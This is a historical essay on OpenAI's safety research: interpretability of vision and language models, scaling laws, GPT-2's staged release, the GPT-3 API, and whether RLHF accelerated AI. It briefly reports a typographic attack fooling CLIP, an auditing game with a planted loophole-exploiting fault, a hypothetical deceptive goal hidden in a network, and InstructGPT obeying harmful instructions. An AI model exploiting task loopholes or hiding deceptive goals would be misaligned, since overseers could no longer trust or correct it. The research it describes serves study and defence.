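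Universality, the claim that similar features form in different networks, had the least support. Olah and his colleagues called their evidence for it anecdotal. They had found curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in four differently built networks, including some trained on photographs of places instead of objects. Both are simple features from early layers, and the same might not hold for complex ones. If universality held, researchers could compile a kind of periodic table of visual features and reuse it. Otherwise they would have to study each important model from scratch and hope that developers didn't replace it every year.

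### Ten neurons that detect curves

Many researchers doubted that networks contained meaningful features much more complex than edges, and some thought that image classifiers relied mostly on texture. The team tested the sceptics' view with curves, which are only slightly more complex than edges and are easy to draw. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) examined ten neurons in one layer of InceptionV1, each of which responds most strongly to curves at a different angle. They wanted to establish that curves cause these neurons to fire, that details such as colour don't matter, that the neurons have no important second function, and that together they cover every angle.

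Feature visualization produced curves every time, even when the researchers rewarded variety. When they rotated a photograph of a curve, one neuron gradually stopped firing and the next one started. They also tested the neurons on thousands of artificial shapes. The best curves raised a neuron's response to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average. Sharp angles had less effect, and changes of colour or brightness made little difference. But barely visible changes in a curve's angle or curvature could shift the response by several standard deviations.

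Cammarata then sorted more than 800 image patches by hand, without seeing how one of the neurons had responded to them. When the neuron fired strongly, the patch nearly always contained a suitable curve. But it very rarely fired strongly. It fired in 11 percent of cases, usually weakly, and Cammarata could see no curve in many of the patches that excited it weakly.

To judge how much the weak cases mattered, the team multiplied each level of firing by how often it occurred, so that one response of 100 counted as much as a hundred responses of 1. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55 percent of the neuron's activity. The researchers attributed the rest to noise and to faint curves that Cammarata had missed, partly because staring at hundreds of curves had given him afterimages. This explanation may be right, but it is the weakest part of their case because they found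 the missed curves with another of their own interpretability tools.

The weights were independent evidence that these neurons detect curves. Each curve detector receives input from simpler curve detectors in the previous layer, and its positive weights are arranged along a curve. The neuron fires when short pieces of curve line up along that arc, and pieces that bend the opposite way suppress it.

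The strictest test was to build the detector by hand. For *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021), Olah wrote a small program that set the weights of hundreds of neurons in five layers of an empty network, working from the team's explanation rather than copying the trained weights. The circuit has about 50,000 weights, but many of its neurons are rotated copies of one another, so a few rules generate most of the weights. When the team showed both networks the same drawn curves, the hand-built neurons responded roughly as the trained ones did across a range of sizes and angles, but they were less robust to changes of colour and texture. The explanation therefore covered the main algorithm but not everything that training had added to it.

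### Words and pictures in CLIP

In 2021 the team turned to CLIP, a newer OpenAI model that learns to match pictures with captions. Its early layers resembled those of other vision models. In the later layers, *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) identified neurons that respond to an idea whether it appears as an image or as text. One fires for photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and his written name. Another fires for the colour yellow and for the words "yellow", "lemon" and "banana". OpenAI compared them to a neuron in a human brain that responded to photographs and sketches of the actress Halle Berry and to her name.

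The project also showed that CLIP can classify an apple as an iPod if somebody tapes a note saying "iPod" to it. This was the closest the team had come to a successful audit of a new model, although the neurons were not the only clue to this flaw. Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, had already noticed that it was learning to read, and he proposed the attack once it was clear that the model used text to classify images. Other people later found that more descriptive captions made the attack much less effective, so the network may represent both the apple and the note.

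Some of the neurons also encoded stereotypes. One, for example, responded to both terrorism and the Middle East. Axios' *Seeing like an AI* (2021) described possible uses for the research in reducing bias and errors. Goh told Fortune (2021) that the results were "maybe evidence" that networks are more comprehensible than people think. Many CLIP neurons fired for several different kinds of thing. The model could often recognise photographs of San Francisco, but the team found no neuron for the city and couldn't explain how the model recognised it.

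### Objections and the team's replies

In 2020 Olah said that the team had analysed thousands of neurons in InceptionV1 and understood about 3,000 of the 10,000 quite well, including about 80 percent of those in the early layers. OpenAI also put images for every neuron on a public website, Microscope, where anyone could check them. The team had therefore not just picked a handful of neurons that happened to make sense, such as those for curves and dogs' heads. But most of the remaining 7,000 were in later layers, which handle more complex concepts. The results also depended on the choice of network. Olah noted that networks trained to play Atari games seemed mostly not to form meaningful features, and OpenAI and DeepMind had run many of their human feedback experiments on agents of that kind.

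The most serious technical obstacle was neurons with several unrelated meanings, which the team called polysemantic. One neuron in InceptionV1 fires for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 possible connections that nobody can interpret separately.

Olah and colleagues suspected that networks save space by using the same neurons for unrelated features. InceptionV1, for example, forms a car detector in one layer, then spreads the car feature over several neurons in the next layer that mainly respond to dogs. As long as cars and dogs rarely appear together, later layers can still tell them apart. The team called this superposition. A layer of $n$ neurons has room for only $n$ directions at exact right angles, but the number of directions at nearly right angles grows exponentially with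 $n$, so a layer can represent far more features than it has neurons, with a little interference between them. In 2020 the team hoped either to "unfold" such networks into separate features or to train networks that didn't mix features in the first place, but had no working method for either.

Researchers later made progress on unfolding with sparse autoencoders. These are small networks that rewrite a layer's activity as a sum of a few features chosen from a long list:

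$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

Here $x$ is the list of neuron outputs, $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $f_i(x)$ is its strength, which training pushes to zero for most features. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) applied the method to the team's original network. Cammarata and his co-authors had noticed gaps in the angles that their ten neurons covered, and thought that neurons responding to two different curves helped fill them. Gorton found more curve detectors in the gaps, each spread over several neurons. One of the double-curve neurons was mostly a mixture of two features, one for each curve. Gorton gave examples and not a systematic survey, but even the best-studied family in the network had members that a neuron-by-neuron search could not find. This supports the claim in "Zoom In" that features are directions, and counts against the team's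 habit of treating neurons as features.

The amount of labour required was another problem. Cammarata and colleagues expected to spend a week on the curve detectors but spent months. The largest circuit that Olah considered carefully understood in 2021 had 50,000 weights, while the largest language models had hundreds of billions. The team replied that the months had gone into studying the detectors in detail, and that researchers can usually identify a neuron's main function in seconds from a feature visualization and some photographs. Olah added that recurring patterns, such as rotated copies, reduce the work, and that researchers might learn to study larger structures directly. He also suggested that society might pay for a great deal of human labour if the stakes were high enough.

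He also expected larger models to be easier to interpret, up to a point. He thought that mid-sized networks are confusing because they lack the capacity to represent the right concepts, that their concepts become clearer as they approach human ability, and that beyond it the concepts become alien. His evidence was that InceptionV1 was easier to interpret than AlexNet, an older and weaker network, but a comparison of two networks is weak evidence about advanced AI.

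None of this proved that interpretability would make AI systems safer. Even if researchers could explain 95 percent of a network's weights, a deceptive goal might depend on the other 5 percent. They could delete the unexplained weights to see how much ability the network loses, but a large loss would only show that they had missed something important. Olah answered that interpretability could be useful even if nobody ever understood a whole system. Researchers might still understand the part that bears on whether the system is manipulating people. Failing that, they might catch some problems some of the time, and at least learn how common such problems are as systems grow more powerful.

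### The approach in 2025 and 2026

Olah left OpenAI in December 2020 and continued this work at Anthropic, on language models. According to Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), a few neurons in language models had a clear meaning, but the vast majority mixed many words and concepts, which held up progress until researchers began using sparse autoencoders. Anthropic then found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its mid-sized models, and used AI systems to label them, which partly addresses the worry about labour. But Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more.

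Anthropic had also tried a larger version of the auditing game. One team planted a fault in a model, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes in its tasks, and other teams tried to diagnose it. Several succeeded, some with help from interpretability tools. Amodei didn't compare teams that had the tools with teams that lacked them, so it is unclear from his account how much the tools helped. He admitted that a gap remained between theory and practical value, but bet strongly that within five to ten years interpretability would work like a medical scan for AI models. Anthropic's own goal was to detect most problems in models reliably by 2027. He is not a neutral judge, since Anthropic also hoped to gain a commercial advantage from the work.

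Other researchers no longer expect to understand models completely. They think today's models are too complicated for anyone to prove that one isn't deceptive, but that partial understanding can help people test and monitor models and investigate incidents. This is close to the fallback Olah described in 2021.

OpenAI has returned to the other remedy that "Zoom In" suggested, training networks that are less tangled to begin with. For *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (OpenAI, 2025), Leo Gao and colleagues trained small language models with most of the weights forced to zero, so that each neuron had only a few dozen connections. They then removed as much of each model as they could while it still performed a simple task. One task was to close quoted text in computer code with the same mark, single or double, that opened it. The remaining circuit used two neurons to detect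 a quotation mark and identify its type, and an attention operation, which copies information from earlier in the text, to carry the answer to the end. The circuit still worked when the researchers deleted the rest of the model, and the model failed when they deleted the circuit.

This result is stronger in one respect than the one from the hand-built curve detectors, because it shows that the model needs the circuit, and only the circuit, for the task. But the task is trivial, and the researchers could only partly explain more complicated behaviour. Making a model of a given size sparser also made it less capable. Larger models eased this trade-off, but sparse models are inefficient to train and run, and these were far smaller than the leading models of the time. Gao and his colleagues judged that reverse engineering had so far been "less immediately useful" than reading the reasoning that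 models write out before they answer, though they warned that this reasoning might not stay informative.

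## Scaling research and staged release as safety work at OpenAI

OpenAI had a third strand of safety work alongside oversight and interpretability. Its supporters held that to make AI safe, a laboratory has to build the most capable models, measure how they improve and control who can use them. Dario Amodei did the most to shape this strand. He led the safety team until 2018 and then directed research, so he both argued for caution and oversaw the training of GPT-2 and GPT-3. Several colleagues on these projects, including Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Tom Brown and Jack Clark, later founded Anthropic with him.

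### The safety case for scaling

Researchers need capable models to test safety methods. Amodei told the journalist Karen Hao in 2019 that he wanted a language model strong enough for a meaningful conversation about human values, which was impossible with a simulated robot doing backflips. Irving and Askell had turned to human debaters to study debate because models were not yet capable enough. A method that works on a weak model may also fail on a strong one, so researchers need to test it on strong models.

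Amodei and his colleagues also wanted to predict progress. If it follows a regular curve, a laboratory can prepare for a model before training it. Finally, the leading laboratory is the first to decide whether to publish a new kind of system, and its choice may influence the others. According to Hao, Amodei argued after GPT-2 that OpenAI should scale up its language models as fast as possible but not release them immediately, so that its lead would give it time for safety work. This is the most contestable part of the case, because every laboratory that accepts it has a reason to race the others.

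Amodei had set out his views on scale in an internal memo, "The Big Blob of Compute", which Kevin Roose described in The Atlantic in September 2026. According to a Chinese summary of Roose's report by 龙, *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*, the memo dates from 2017, is 26 pages long and treats machine intelligence as essentially a function of scale. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei recalled to Patel that he had written that clever new techniques mostly don't matter and had listed about seven things that do: computing power, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that keeps working at any scale, and a couple of ways to keep the calculations numerically stable.

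The summary credits the memo with turning OpenAI towards large language models. Amodei said that the memo wasn't about language models in particular, and that robotics and game-playing were equally serious options then. He told Patel that even in 2019 he gave the idea only about a 50 percent chance of being right.

### The scaling laws

In January 2020 the team published measurements that supported part of the memo. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many models, the largest about two million times the size of the smallest, and recorded each one's loss. The loss is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the piece of text that actually came next. Lower is better. When a model has enough data and trains for long enough, its loss follows a power law:

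$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076}, \qquad N_c \approx 8.8 \times 10^{13}$$

Here $N$ is the number of weights, excluding those that encode the vocabulary and the positions of words. Making a model ten times larger cuts its loss by 16 percent, because $10^{-0.076}$ is 0.84. The formula predicts a loss of 2.30 for a model with 1.5 billion weights, the largest the team trained, and 1.93 for one with 15 billion. The typical probability the model assigns to the right continuation therefore rises from about 10 percent to 14.5 percent. Returns diminish quickly, and halving the loss would take a model about 9,000 times larger.

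Similar laws held for the amount of data and computing power. The shape of a network mattered much less; a model with 6 layers came within 3 percent of the loss of one with 48. For ten times the computing power, Kaplan and his co-authors recommended a model about 5.4 times larger but less than twice as much data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) connects this advice to the development of very large models such as GPT-3. Researchers at DeepMind revised the advice in 2022, after finding that data should grow about as fast as the model.

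Kaplan and colleagues called their equations a predictive framework but had no theory to explain them. They also noticed that two of the equations contradict each other at around a trillion weights, so the trends had to break down at or before that size, which they could estimate only to within a factor of ten.

The main limitation of the scaling laws for safety is that they predict loss, not abilities. Kaplan and his co-authors warned that a smooth improvement in loss might hide sudden changes in what a model can do, just as steady economic growth does not show which technologies produce it. A laboratory could therefore forecast how well its next model would predict text, but not whether it could write convincing propaganda.

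### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI had already faced that question with GPT-2, which it announced on 14 February 2019. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) described a model with 1.5 billion weights that could continue almost any passage of text. OpenAI published only a much smaller version and withheld the full model, the training code and the data because it feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate abuse, spam and phishing. In May it adopted the name "staged release" for its plan to publish larger versions one at a time and assess the effects of each.

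| Date in 2019 | Weights in the version released | Share of the full model |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | 8% |
| May | 355 million | 23% |
| 20 August | 774 million | 50% |
| 5 November | 1,558 million | 100% |

(OpenAI first gave the smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.)

Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, gives the fullest account of the decision. It draws on 42 interviews, some with OpenAI staff under pseudonyms. A senior employee recalled generating false stories about Theresa May and Brexit and being alarmed at how good they were on the first try. People had told this employee not to release the model before the American elections of November 2018. In January 2019 Google researchers listed "generating realistic, long articles" among the exciting uses of a related system, and OpenAI's staff decided to draw attention to the risks before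 somebody else published a similar model without mentioning them.

They also had a longer-term motive. The same employee said that publication norms had to start changing while the idea still seemed like a joke, or the field would not be ready when it mattered.

OpenAI gave four outside research groups access to the larger models. *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* reported that in a Cornell study, 72 percent of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real *New York Times* articles. A person had chosen the GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would. Automatic detectors were accurate in the low to mid-90s percent range, but OpenAI thought a useful one would need at least 99.9 percent accuracy. A detector that is wrong about 5 percent of genuine posts will flag 50,000 of every million.

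By November, OpenAI had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but its *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". The company admitted that it couldn't be aware of every threat. The finding is reassuring about the smaller versions, but it doesn't show whether withholding the full model prevented any harm, because hardly anyone outside OpenAI had access to it.

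### Publicity or needless secrecy

Many researchers thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger, and some called the announcement a publicity stunt. The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* urged the company to release the model. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) set out a case for release but left open whether OpenAI should have released the model. Other researchers were annoyed that journalists had tried GPT-2 before scientists could.

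Shevlane pointed out that a laboratory that calls its model dangerous almost inevitably implies that the model is a breakthrough, so the warning sounded like a bid for credit. GPT-2 had improved the record perplexity on one standard test only from 18.3 to 17.5. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between. One researcher joked that 0.8 points had made the model dangerous. But as Kaplan and his co-authors later warned, a small gain on such a measure can accompany a large change in ability. OpenAI's staff were also reacting to the text GPT-2 produced, not to its score.

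The charge that OpenAI was seeking publicity is hard to test. The announcement attracted attention, and OpenAI used it to advertise jobs. But the staff's accounts suggest that they were worried for months beforehand, although they had an interest in telling the story that way.

Critics complained that secrecy was futile because others could reproduce GPT-2. Shevlane estimated that training a copy would cost $25,000 to $50,000 in computing. OpenAI had acknowledged from the start that others could do it, but argued that its policy would reduce the number who did and give people time to discuss the consequences.

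In June 2019 Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced that he had reproduced GPT-2 and planned to publish his model. Clark explained the possible misuses to him in a call, but didn't fully convince him. A researcher from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute then argued that GPT-2 was not very dangerous, but that publishing a copy would weaken a norm of caution that might matter for later systems, and Leahy immediately changed his mind. His model was considerably worse than the original. Two graduate students at Brown University published a closer copy in August, and Salesforce released a slightly larger model in September.

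Shevlane judged the policy a partial success that delayed public access to a comparable model by about four to seven months. A norm of withholding models had begun to form, though it did not bind anyone who disagreed with it. Several other companies held back models, but not always for safety reasons. AI21, an Israeli company, thought people were overstating the risk of fake news but followed OpenAI out of respect. NVIDIA withheld a larger model to avoid bad publicity, according to one of OpenAI's staff, but still published the code for training it.

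### Brundage's objection

In March 2025, OpenAI gave a different account of this episode. It wrote that it had once expected artificial general intelligence to arrive in a sudden jump, so it had treated existing systems, such as GPT-2, with more caution than their apparent power justified. Zvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, quoted the company as calling this caution "disproportionate". OpenAI now saw progress as gradual and preferred "iterative deployment", which means releasing systems, learning from their use and improving the safeguards.

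Miles Brundage, who had worked on the GPT-2 release and later led OpenAI's policy research, accused the company of rewriting history. He said that none of the caution had depended on expecting a sudden jump (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*). OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared what it learned at each, which was already iterative deployment. He accepted that an immediate release would probably have turned out fine, but said this did not make it responsible given what people knew in 2019. He worried that under the company's new account, staff would have to prove a danger was imminent before anyone acted on it.

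The documents from 2019 mostly support Brundage's account. OpenAI cited fake news, spam and impersonation in the announcement, and phishing when it later described the same release in a submission to the American government. OpenAI's version has some basis too, since staff did regard GPT-2 as practice for more dangerous systems. But such practice would make sense whether they expected those systems to arrive suddenly or gradually.

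### GPT-3 and controlled access

GPT-3 had 175 billion weights, over 100 times as many as GPT-2, and took over 100 times as much computing power to train. It could pick up a task from one or two examples. For example, given one English phrase with its French translation and then the word "cheese", it could respond with "fromage".

The Information reported in August 2026 that Amodei's safety team worried before training began that GPT-3 might amount to artificial general intelligence, and that this held up a $1 billion investment from Microsoft for months. The report is translated in 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026). OpenAI then delayed the GPT-3 paper by some months and released it in May 2020 without a blog post to announce it. A senior employee told Shevlane that the staff had deliberately made the paper long and dull.

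In June OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 through an application programming interface, or API. Customers sent text over the internet and received the model's continuation, while the weights stayed on OpenAI's computers. The company could vet developers, scan inputs and outputs, and cut off anyone who broke its rules. It never had these controls over GPT-2, because it could not recall a model that people had already downloaded. The API also let outside researchers study GPT-3 without receiving a copy. The controls lasted longer, too, because few groups could afford to train a rival model.

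But the API was also OpenAI's first commercial product, and it undid the effort to avoid attention. Discussion of GPT-3 on Twitter increased sharply in July, nearly two months after the paper, when early customers posted examples of the model writing working software. Amodei and Altman disagreed over which customers should get access.

### The promise to assist a safer project

If several laboratories reason that they must lead to make AI safe, they will push one another to go faster. To counter this, OpenAI promised in its 2018 Charter to stop competing with, and start assisting, any project that shared its values, took safety seriously and came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did. The Charter's example of "close" was a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

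The clause committed OpenAI to giving up its lead when a race would be most dangerous. However, it left the details to later agreements, and OpenAI itself would have to judge whether a competitor was careful enough and near enough to success. Funding also complicated the promise. By one account, Amodei thought OpenAI would most likely carry it out by being acquired, so he wanted to make sure Microsoft could not veto an acquisition. This became another of his disputes with Altman.

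### Capabilities research under another name?

Leahy, who by 2020 was studying large language models full-time, came to think that this whole line of work had done harm. He told Shevlane that before GPT-3 most researchers had thought scaling was silly, that this had usefully slowed progress, and that OpenAI had "just torched all of that". Hao reported that GPT-3 persuaded DeepMind to put more resources into large language models, although Google as a whole did not change course until after ChatGPT in 2022.

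The objection applies most clearly to the scaling laws paper. Its closing discussion recommends research on training larger models and doesn't mention safety. The results were as useful to a careless developer as to a careful one, and OpenAI published them. Publishing them seems inconsistent with Amodei's efforts to have research reviewed for dangerous information, which 凤凰网 also describes. If the purpose was to prepare for stronger models, OpenAI could have made its forecasts in private.

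Staged release and the API's controls are harder to dismiss, because they reduced OpenAI's goodwill among researchers and its freedom to publish, and restricted how people could use the models. They were safety measures, but they managed risks from models that OpenAI had itself chosen to build. These measures justify building the models only if somebody else would soon have built them with less care. That is plausible for GPT-2, which students reproduced within months. It is much less clear for GPT-3, which cost far more and followed an approach that few others were then pursuing.

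Safety researchers did need capable models to study. OpenAI's later work on summarizing Reddit posts and books depended on models of the GPT-3 type and could not have been done on GPT-1. But that is an argument for giving safety researchers access to strong models, not for having their own laboratory build them first or as fast as possible.

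## Did research on human feedback speed up AI capabilities?

OpenAI's safety team developed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to make AI systems do what people want. Such systems are also easier to sell, and some critics think the team brought dangerous AI closer by making them possible. Evaluating this criticism requires estimating how much later powerful AI would arrive if the team had not done this work between 2017 and 2020, and whether the work helped safety enough to justify losing that time.

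### What human feedback added to GPT-3

The best early evidence comes from InstructGPT, a group of models that OpenAI's Alignment team made from GPT-3 and tested on customers' requests. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe three stages of training, which relied on about 40 contractors:

1. The contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them.
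2. For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine of the models' answers. A reward model learned to predict these rankings. Ranking nine answers yields 36 comparisons.
3. Reinforcement learning trained the model from the first stage to score highly on the reward model, using 31,000 more prompts that needed no human labels.

Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, contractors chose InstructGPT 85 percent of the time, or 71 percent if GPT-3 also received examples of how to respond. GPT-3 often failed to treat a request as an instruction. When asked in French for a story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, GPT-3 wrote three more requests for stories, while InstructGPT wrote the story.

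InstructGPT beat the first-stage model 73.4 percent of the time, a large advantage. This comparison is more relevant to the dispute because it separates the effect of human feedback from that of simple imitation. As with the Reddit summaries, though, it is not quite fair, because the second stage used a lot of extra human work.

The extra training took little compute. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, a unit equal to one day's work by a computer that performs $10^{15}$ calculations per second. Imitation took 4.9 and reinforcement learning took 60, together 1.8 percent of the pretraining figure. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, aligning existing models was a better investment than training larger ones. They meant this as good news for safety, but it would also interest a company that cared only about sales.

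Human feedback lowered the model's scores on several standard tests. The team called this an "alignment tax" and worried that a high one would tempt developers to leave their models unaligned. To reduce it, they added a third term to the quantity that training maximizes:

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\rho(y|x)} + \gamma \log \pi(z)$$

The first two terms are the reward and the penalty from the 2019 experiments, except that $\rho$ now stands for the first-stage model. The third term keeps training the model to predict text of the kind GPT-3 originally learned from, where $z$ is that text and $\gamma$ sets the weight of this term. The scores below are for the largest models, which were given a few worked examples before each question, and higher scores are better.

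| Test | GPT-3 | Human feedback without the third term | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading with arithmetic (DROP) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| Answering from a passage (SQuAD v2) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| Translating French into English | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

On these tests, human feedback mostly made GPT-3's existing abilities easier to use and did not make the model much more capable. If it sped up AI progress, it probably did so indirectly, through products and the money they attracted.

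InstructGPT had mixed results as a safety measure. When working from a given text, it made up information in 21 percent of answers, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. But it usually obeyed harmful instructions, and when told to be biased, it produced more toxic text than GPT-3. The team had chosen to prioritize helpfulness to the user during training.

### ChatGPT and the case that it accelerated AI

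In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it described as a sibling of InstructGPT and offered free during a trial period. The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January, and its analysts could not recall a consumer internet app that had grown faster. Altman had built it with billions of dollars from Microsoft, according to Fortune's *The inside story of ChatGPT*. Hao reported that alarmed leaders at Google then merged the company's two AI laboratories. Hao also reported that Chinese companies and investors became enthusiastic about funding very large models only after they saw that such a product could make money.

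Oliver Habryka, who ran the online forum LessWrong and a Berkeley office for people working on AI risk, had expected something like this. In October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared, he wrote to colleagues that RLHF would lead to "new products that will cause lots of money to go into AI research". He published the message the next year in *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, which explained why he was closing the office. He deserves some credit for the prediction, though he did not say how large the effect would be.

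Habryka gave a fuller argument in early 2023, in the discussion under Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that earlier chatbots had been hard to sell largely because companies could not stop them from saying controversial things, and that human feedback removed this obstacle because it gives developers finer control than imitation does. ChatGPT then set off a race between Microsoft and Google, two companies he considered less careful than the laboratories already in the lead. He estimated that ChatGPT's effect was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI and credited RLHF with at least half of that effect.

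Habryka also worried about the kind of AI that this research encouraged. In his October message, he warned against training models directly on the internet, which he thought would push them towards acting as agents, make them harder to supervise and create more commercial uses. OpenAI had already taken a step in this direction with WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained with human feedback to answer questions using a web browser.

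### Christiano's defence

Christiano, who had led much of the work, replied that human feedback made little difference to when powerful AI would arrive. He thought imitation worked nearly as well, companies had other ways to fix the most obvious problems, and somebody would have adopted RLHF once it mattered commercially. His main example was John Schulman, who led the team that built ChatGPT. Schulman specialized in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3, and Christiano expected that Schulman would have found RLHF or an equally good method.

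He instead attributed ChatGPT's success to its being a conversational assistant that anyone could use, released when most people had not noticed how much language models had improved. Earlier models had mainly been available to programmers. He thought people were bound to notice the improvement eventually, probably when GPT-4 came out. He also argued that holding back useful products might only postpone progress. People would underestimate AI for longer and then invest more suddenly, when systems were stronger and there was less time to react.

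Christiano guessed that his work on human feedback and early language models had put him among the 100 people who had done most to speed up AI, but not among the top ten. He thought this work had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. He was estimating his own contribution, so his figure doesn't directly contradict Habryka's estimate for ChatGPT.

He argued that the work was beneficial because later safety research, including debate and recursive reward modeling, depends on it. Before 2017, most machine learning researchers he spoke to thought that training on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they took little interest in what might go wrong with it. He had considered using a program in place of human judges in the first experiments, but Amodei, then his manager, persuaded him that real people would be more convincing. If the demonstration changed researchers' minds,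 that supports his case for its value, but it also weakens the argument that the work had little influence on when others adopted the method.

Some people in the same debate suggested that safety researchers could have left RLHF to product staff, who would need it anyway, and studied the problems it doesn't solve. Christiano answered that doing RLHF early let researchers start on those problems sooner. But he conceded that most of the follow-up work had gone poorly with GPT-3 and begun to work only with later models, so the team could have waited. He had expected debate and similar methods to show interesting results on Curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, and said he was wrong by about two orders of magnitude.

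### Whether scale mattered more

Christiano thought critics had a better argument against safety-minded researchers helping to train large language models at all. He accepted that OpenAI as a whole had sped up AI and had given too little weight to the downsides. Habryka partly agreed about the causes of the speedup. He guessed that the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 had increased total investment more than the step from GPT-3.5, the model underlying ChatGPT, to ChatGPT.

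The order of events supports them. According to Hao, OpenAI researchers showed an enlarged GPT-2 to Bill Gates in April 2019, which helped overcome his doubts about Microsoft's first investment, of $1 billion. OpenAI published its first results on human feedback for language models only that September, and in 2020 it began selling access to GPT-3, which had not had such training. Large models could therefore attract money before anyone had trained them to follow instructions.

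The revenue and human feedback explanations overlap. If RLHF made products better and companies spent the resulting revenue on larger models, then RLHF also caused some of the acceleration from scale. Estimating how much would require knowing how well the same models would have sold if they had been trained with the next best method.

### What can be checked

Some of the claims in this dispute concern events that did happen, and both men got some of them wrong or overstated them.

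Habryka called RLHF approximately the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, but Christiano pointed out that GPT-3.5 was a substantially more capable model than GPT-3. Habryka also wrote that ChatGPT came out a year and a half after GPT-3, but the gap was two and a half years. The longer gap strengthens his argument, because other companies had more time to build such a product and did not.

He also said that Anthropic, which had many of the same people, was the only other capabilities-focused laboratory to have set up its own RLHF system. DeepMind had in fact published Sparrow, a chatbot trained with human feedback, in September 2022. But Sparrow was not an independent invention either, because its authors included Irving, who had led OpenAI's early work on human feedback for language models.

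Independent work on human feedback came from smaller projects. Ouyang and colleagues list research that used it as a reward for translation in 2018 and for dialogue and summaries in 2019. By 2021, other researchers were also training language models to follow written instructions without human comparisons, using large collections of existing tasks, of which FLAN and T0 were the best known. When Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on each collection, contractors preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78 percent of the time and to the T0 model 79 percent of the time, though InstructGPT had an advantage because the prompts came from OpenAI's customers. The basic ideas were clearly available elsewhere, so a very long delay without the group's work is unlikely. But nobody outside the group's circle had combined human feedback with a very large model in a popular general assistant.

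Christiano's claim that imitation works nearly as well as RLHF is hard to reconcile with InstructGPT's 73.4 percent win rate. He relied partly on a comparison of two later OpenAI models, and thought text-davinci-003, trained with RLHF, was a real but modest improvement over text-davinci-002, trained by imitation. A buyer might not pay much for a modest average improvement, but as Habryka and another commenter pointed out, a company worried about embarrassing answers also cares about the worst cases.

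Habryka thought Microsoft's chatbot Sydney showed what happens without RLHF. Microsoft released it in February 2023, and it soon became notorious for hostile replies. But his account of its training rested on another commenter's guesses, and a different commenter replied that Microsoft had simply trained it badly. Sydney repeated itself in ways that text-davinci-002 and Google's chatbot LaMDA did not, though neither had used RLHF.

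Schulman's account partly supports each side. In a 2023 interview for the University of California, Berkeley, he told Manke that the safety team had developed the method to align models with human preferences, and that he decided to "jump on the bandwagon" around the time GPT-3 finished training. So Schulman, whom Christiano expected to adopt RLHF anyway, had taken it from Christiano's team. But Schulman thought ChatGPT caught on because it was easier to use than earlier models of similar quality. About 30 or 40 friends and relatives of staff had tested it, and none had raved about it.

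He also said that GPT-4 had finished training before ChatGPT came out. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so without ChatGPT the public might have noticed the progress only about four months later. But OpenAI also used RLHF on GPT-4, so the four months are an estimate of the effect of ChatGPT's launch and don't measure how much later RLHF would otherwise have been developed.

In 2024, Patel remarked that the current GPT-4 scored about 100 Elo points higher than the original, which under the standard Elo formula means it would win about 64 percent of comparisons between the two. Schulman replied that most of this gain came from "post-training", the training done after the pretraining stage. Post-training includes better data and different kinds of annotation as well as RLHF, so only some of the gain supports Habryka's view.

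Nobody can check the remaining claims in the same way. Google already had conversational models, Meena and LaMDA, but people used them more for fun than for practical work, according to TwinMind's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, a machine-written summary of Schulman's interview with Patel. We can only guess whether Google would have turned one into a general assistant without pressure from OpenAI, or whether a chatbot trained only by imitation would have reached 100 million people.

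### How the answer depends on the delay

The two men's estimates moved closer once they had agreed on terms. Habryka estimated total investment in AI in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so his extra $10 billion was an increase of 2 to 5 percent, which Christiano was willing to accept. Christiano estimated that without ChatGPT's release, powerful AI would have come one to four weeks later, while Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. Habryka attributed at least half of that delay to RLHF, which would be a minimum of four to eight weeks.

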